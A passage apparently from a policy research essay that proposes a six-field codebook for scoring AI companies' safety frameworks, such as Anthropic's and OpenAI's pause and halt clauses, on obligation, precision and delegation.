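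The current rules for changing the policy are similar. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", a task that treaty parties sometimes give to a court.

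The older promise to pause shows why coders should record revisability separately from obligation. After Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, readers argued online about how firm it had been. One commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old text was worded as unconditional and stated the conditions for pausing very clearly. The commenter treated whether Anthropic might later change those conditions as a different issue. Coders could likewise give the old clause a high code for obligation for the period it was in force, and note separately that the company could replace it.

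A company can also do more than its framework requires. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent safety measures as "voluntary and unilateral". The policy already left Anthropic free to pause in circumstances its duties didn't cover. Outsiders therefore can't count on a pause when a commitment is coded low or medium on obligation, but the company may still choose to pause.

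Contract measures of discretion help with some of these problems because they focus on who decides and by what test. Suppose the company in the earlier example keeps "will" and writes "We will pause deployment if we determine that the model crosses the threshold". The hedging share, specificity and DIMI are all still zero. The cosine similarity to the original is 13 / √(12 × 17), or 0.91, almost the same as for the change to "may". A parser would still find an obligation. But the duty now depends on the company's own judgement, so a model could cross the threshold without the company being obliged to pause.

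Ash and colleagues assume that employers decide whatever the text leaves out, and the same assumption makes sense for AI companies. If a clause doesn't specify who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, the coder should record that the company decides.

Contract measures can't make up for a framework's lack of a counterparty, though. If the framework promises "reasonable efforts", the company that wrote it may be the only judge of whether its efforts were reasonable.

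### A minimal codebook

Stelling and colleagues scored the content of twelve frameworks, but did not give each clause separate codes for obligation, precision and delegation. Neither did Coggins and colleagues or Williams and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues also describe two earlier proposals for grading frameworks, neither of which had been applied by its authors. One is a rubric with seven criteria, graded from A to F, and the other has nine broad criteria, including clarity and robustness. Clarity is close to precision, but a single grade for it would not show whether the unclear part was a trigger or a duty.

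A simple codebook could use six fields for each clause. The table applies them to clauses 2 and 6.

| Field | What to record | Anthropic's duty to delay | OpenAI's duty to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act | Anthropic | OpenAI, by implication |
| Trigger | What starts the duty | Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A model reaches a Critical threshold |
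| Duty | The act, and whether the clause requires it, urges it or permits it | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Halt further development, worded as an instruction under the heading "guidelines" |
| Exception | What suspends or ends the duty | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard |
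| Decision-maker | Who applies the trigger and the exception | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee |
| Outside check | Whether an outsider can see the evidence, publish findings or overrule the company | Reviewers can publish findings on some risk reports | None in the clause |

The fields correspond to the three treaty dimensions. The duty and the exception determine obligation. The trigger, duty and exception each need a precision code, because a clause can describe an action exactly but leave its start or end open. The decision-maker and the outside check determine delegation. As with treaties, researchers should keep the codes separate instead of adding them up.

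Coders also need to record some facts once for each document: the version, its dates, any law that makes it binding, who can amend it, and how much notice they must give. With these facts recorded separately, coders don't have to lower the obligation code of every clause because the framework can be revised. Researchers can also update the legal status when a statute takes effect, without recoding the wording.

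The disagreements over the six clauses suggest some further rules:

- **Present tense:** code "we do not deploy" as a promise if it concerns future conduct that the company controls, and record the tense.
- **Headings and definitions:** read the heading above a clause and any definition it uses before choosing a code. This would alert coders to "guidelines" and stop them from treating "Critical" as a vague adjective.
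- **Other sections:** follow references within the document, and record separately any general provision that affects the clause, such as Anthropic's annual compliance review.
- **Alternatives:** record every way to satisfy a duty. When a risk report describes safeguards, Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It can therefore keep the promise by reporting that it has changed a safeguard.
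- **Limits on outside checks:** record what the company can withhold or remove. METR could publish its review of Anthropic's report, but Anthropic could redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether the company had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing.

Two coders should independently apply the codebook to perhaps 50 clauses from several companies and calculate their agreement for each field. They should publish the raw agreement beside kappa, because most clauses may have no outside check, and kappa can be low when one answer is that common, even if the coders usually agree. If they often disagree about triggers, they should compare their reasons before rewriting the instructions. Sometimes one coder will have missed a definition, but in cases like Anthropic's "highly capable" model, both readings may be reasonable, and the dataset should keep both codes.
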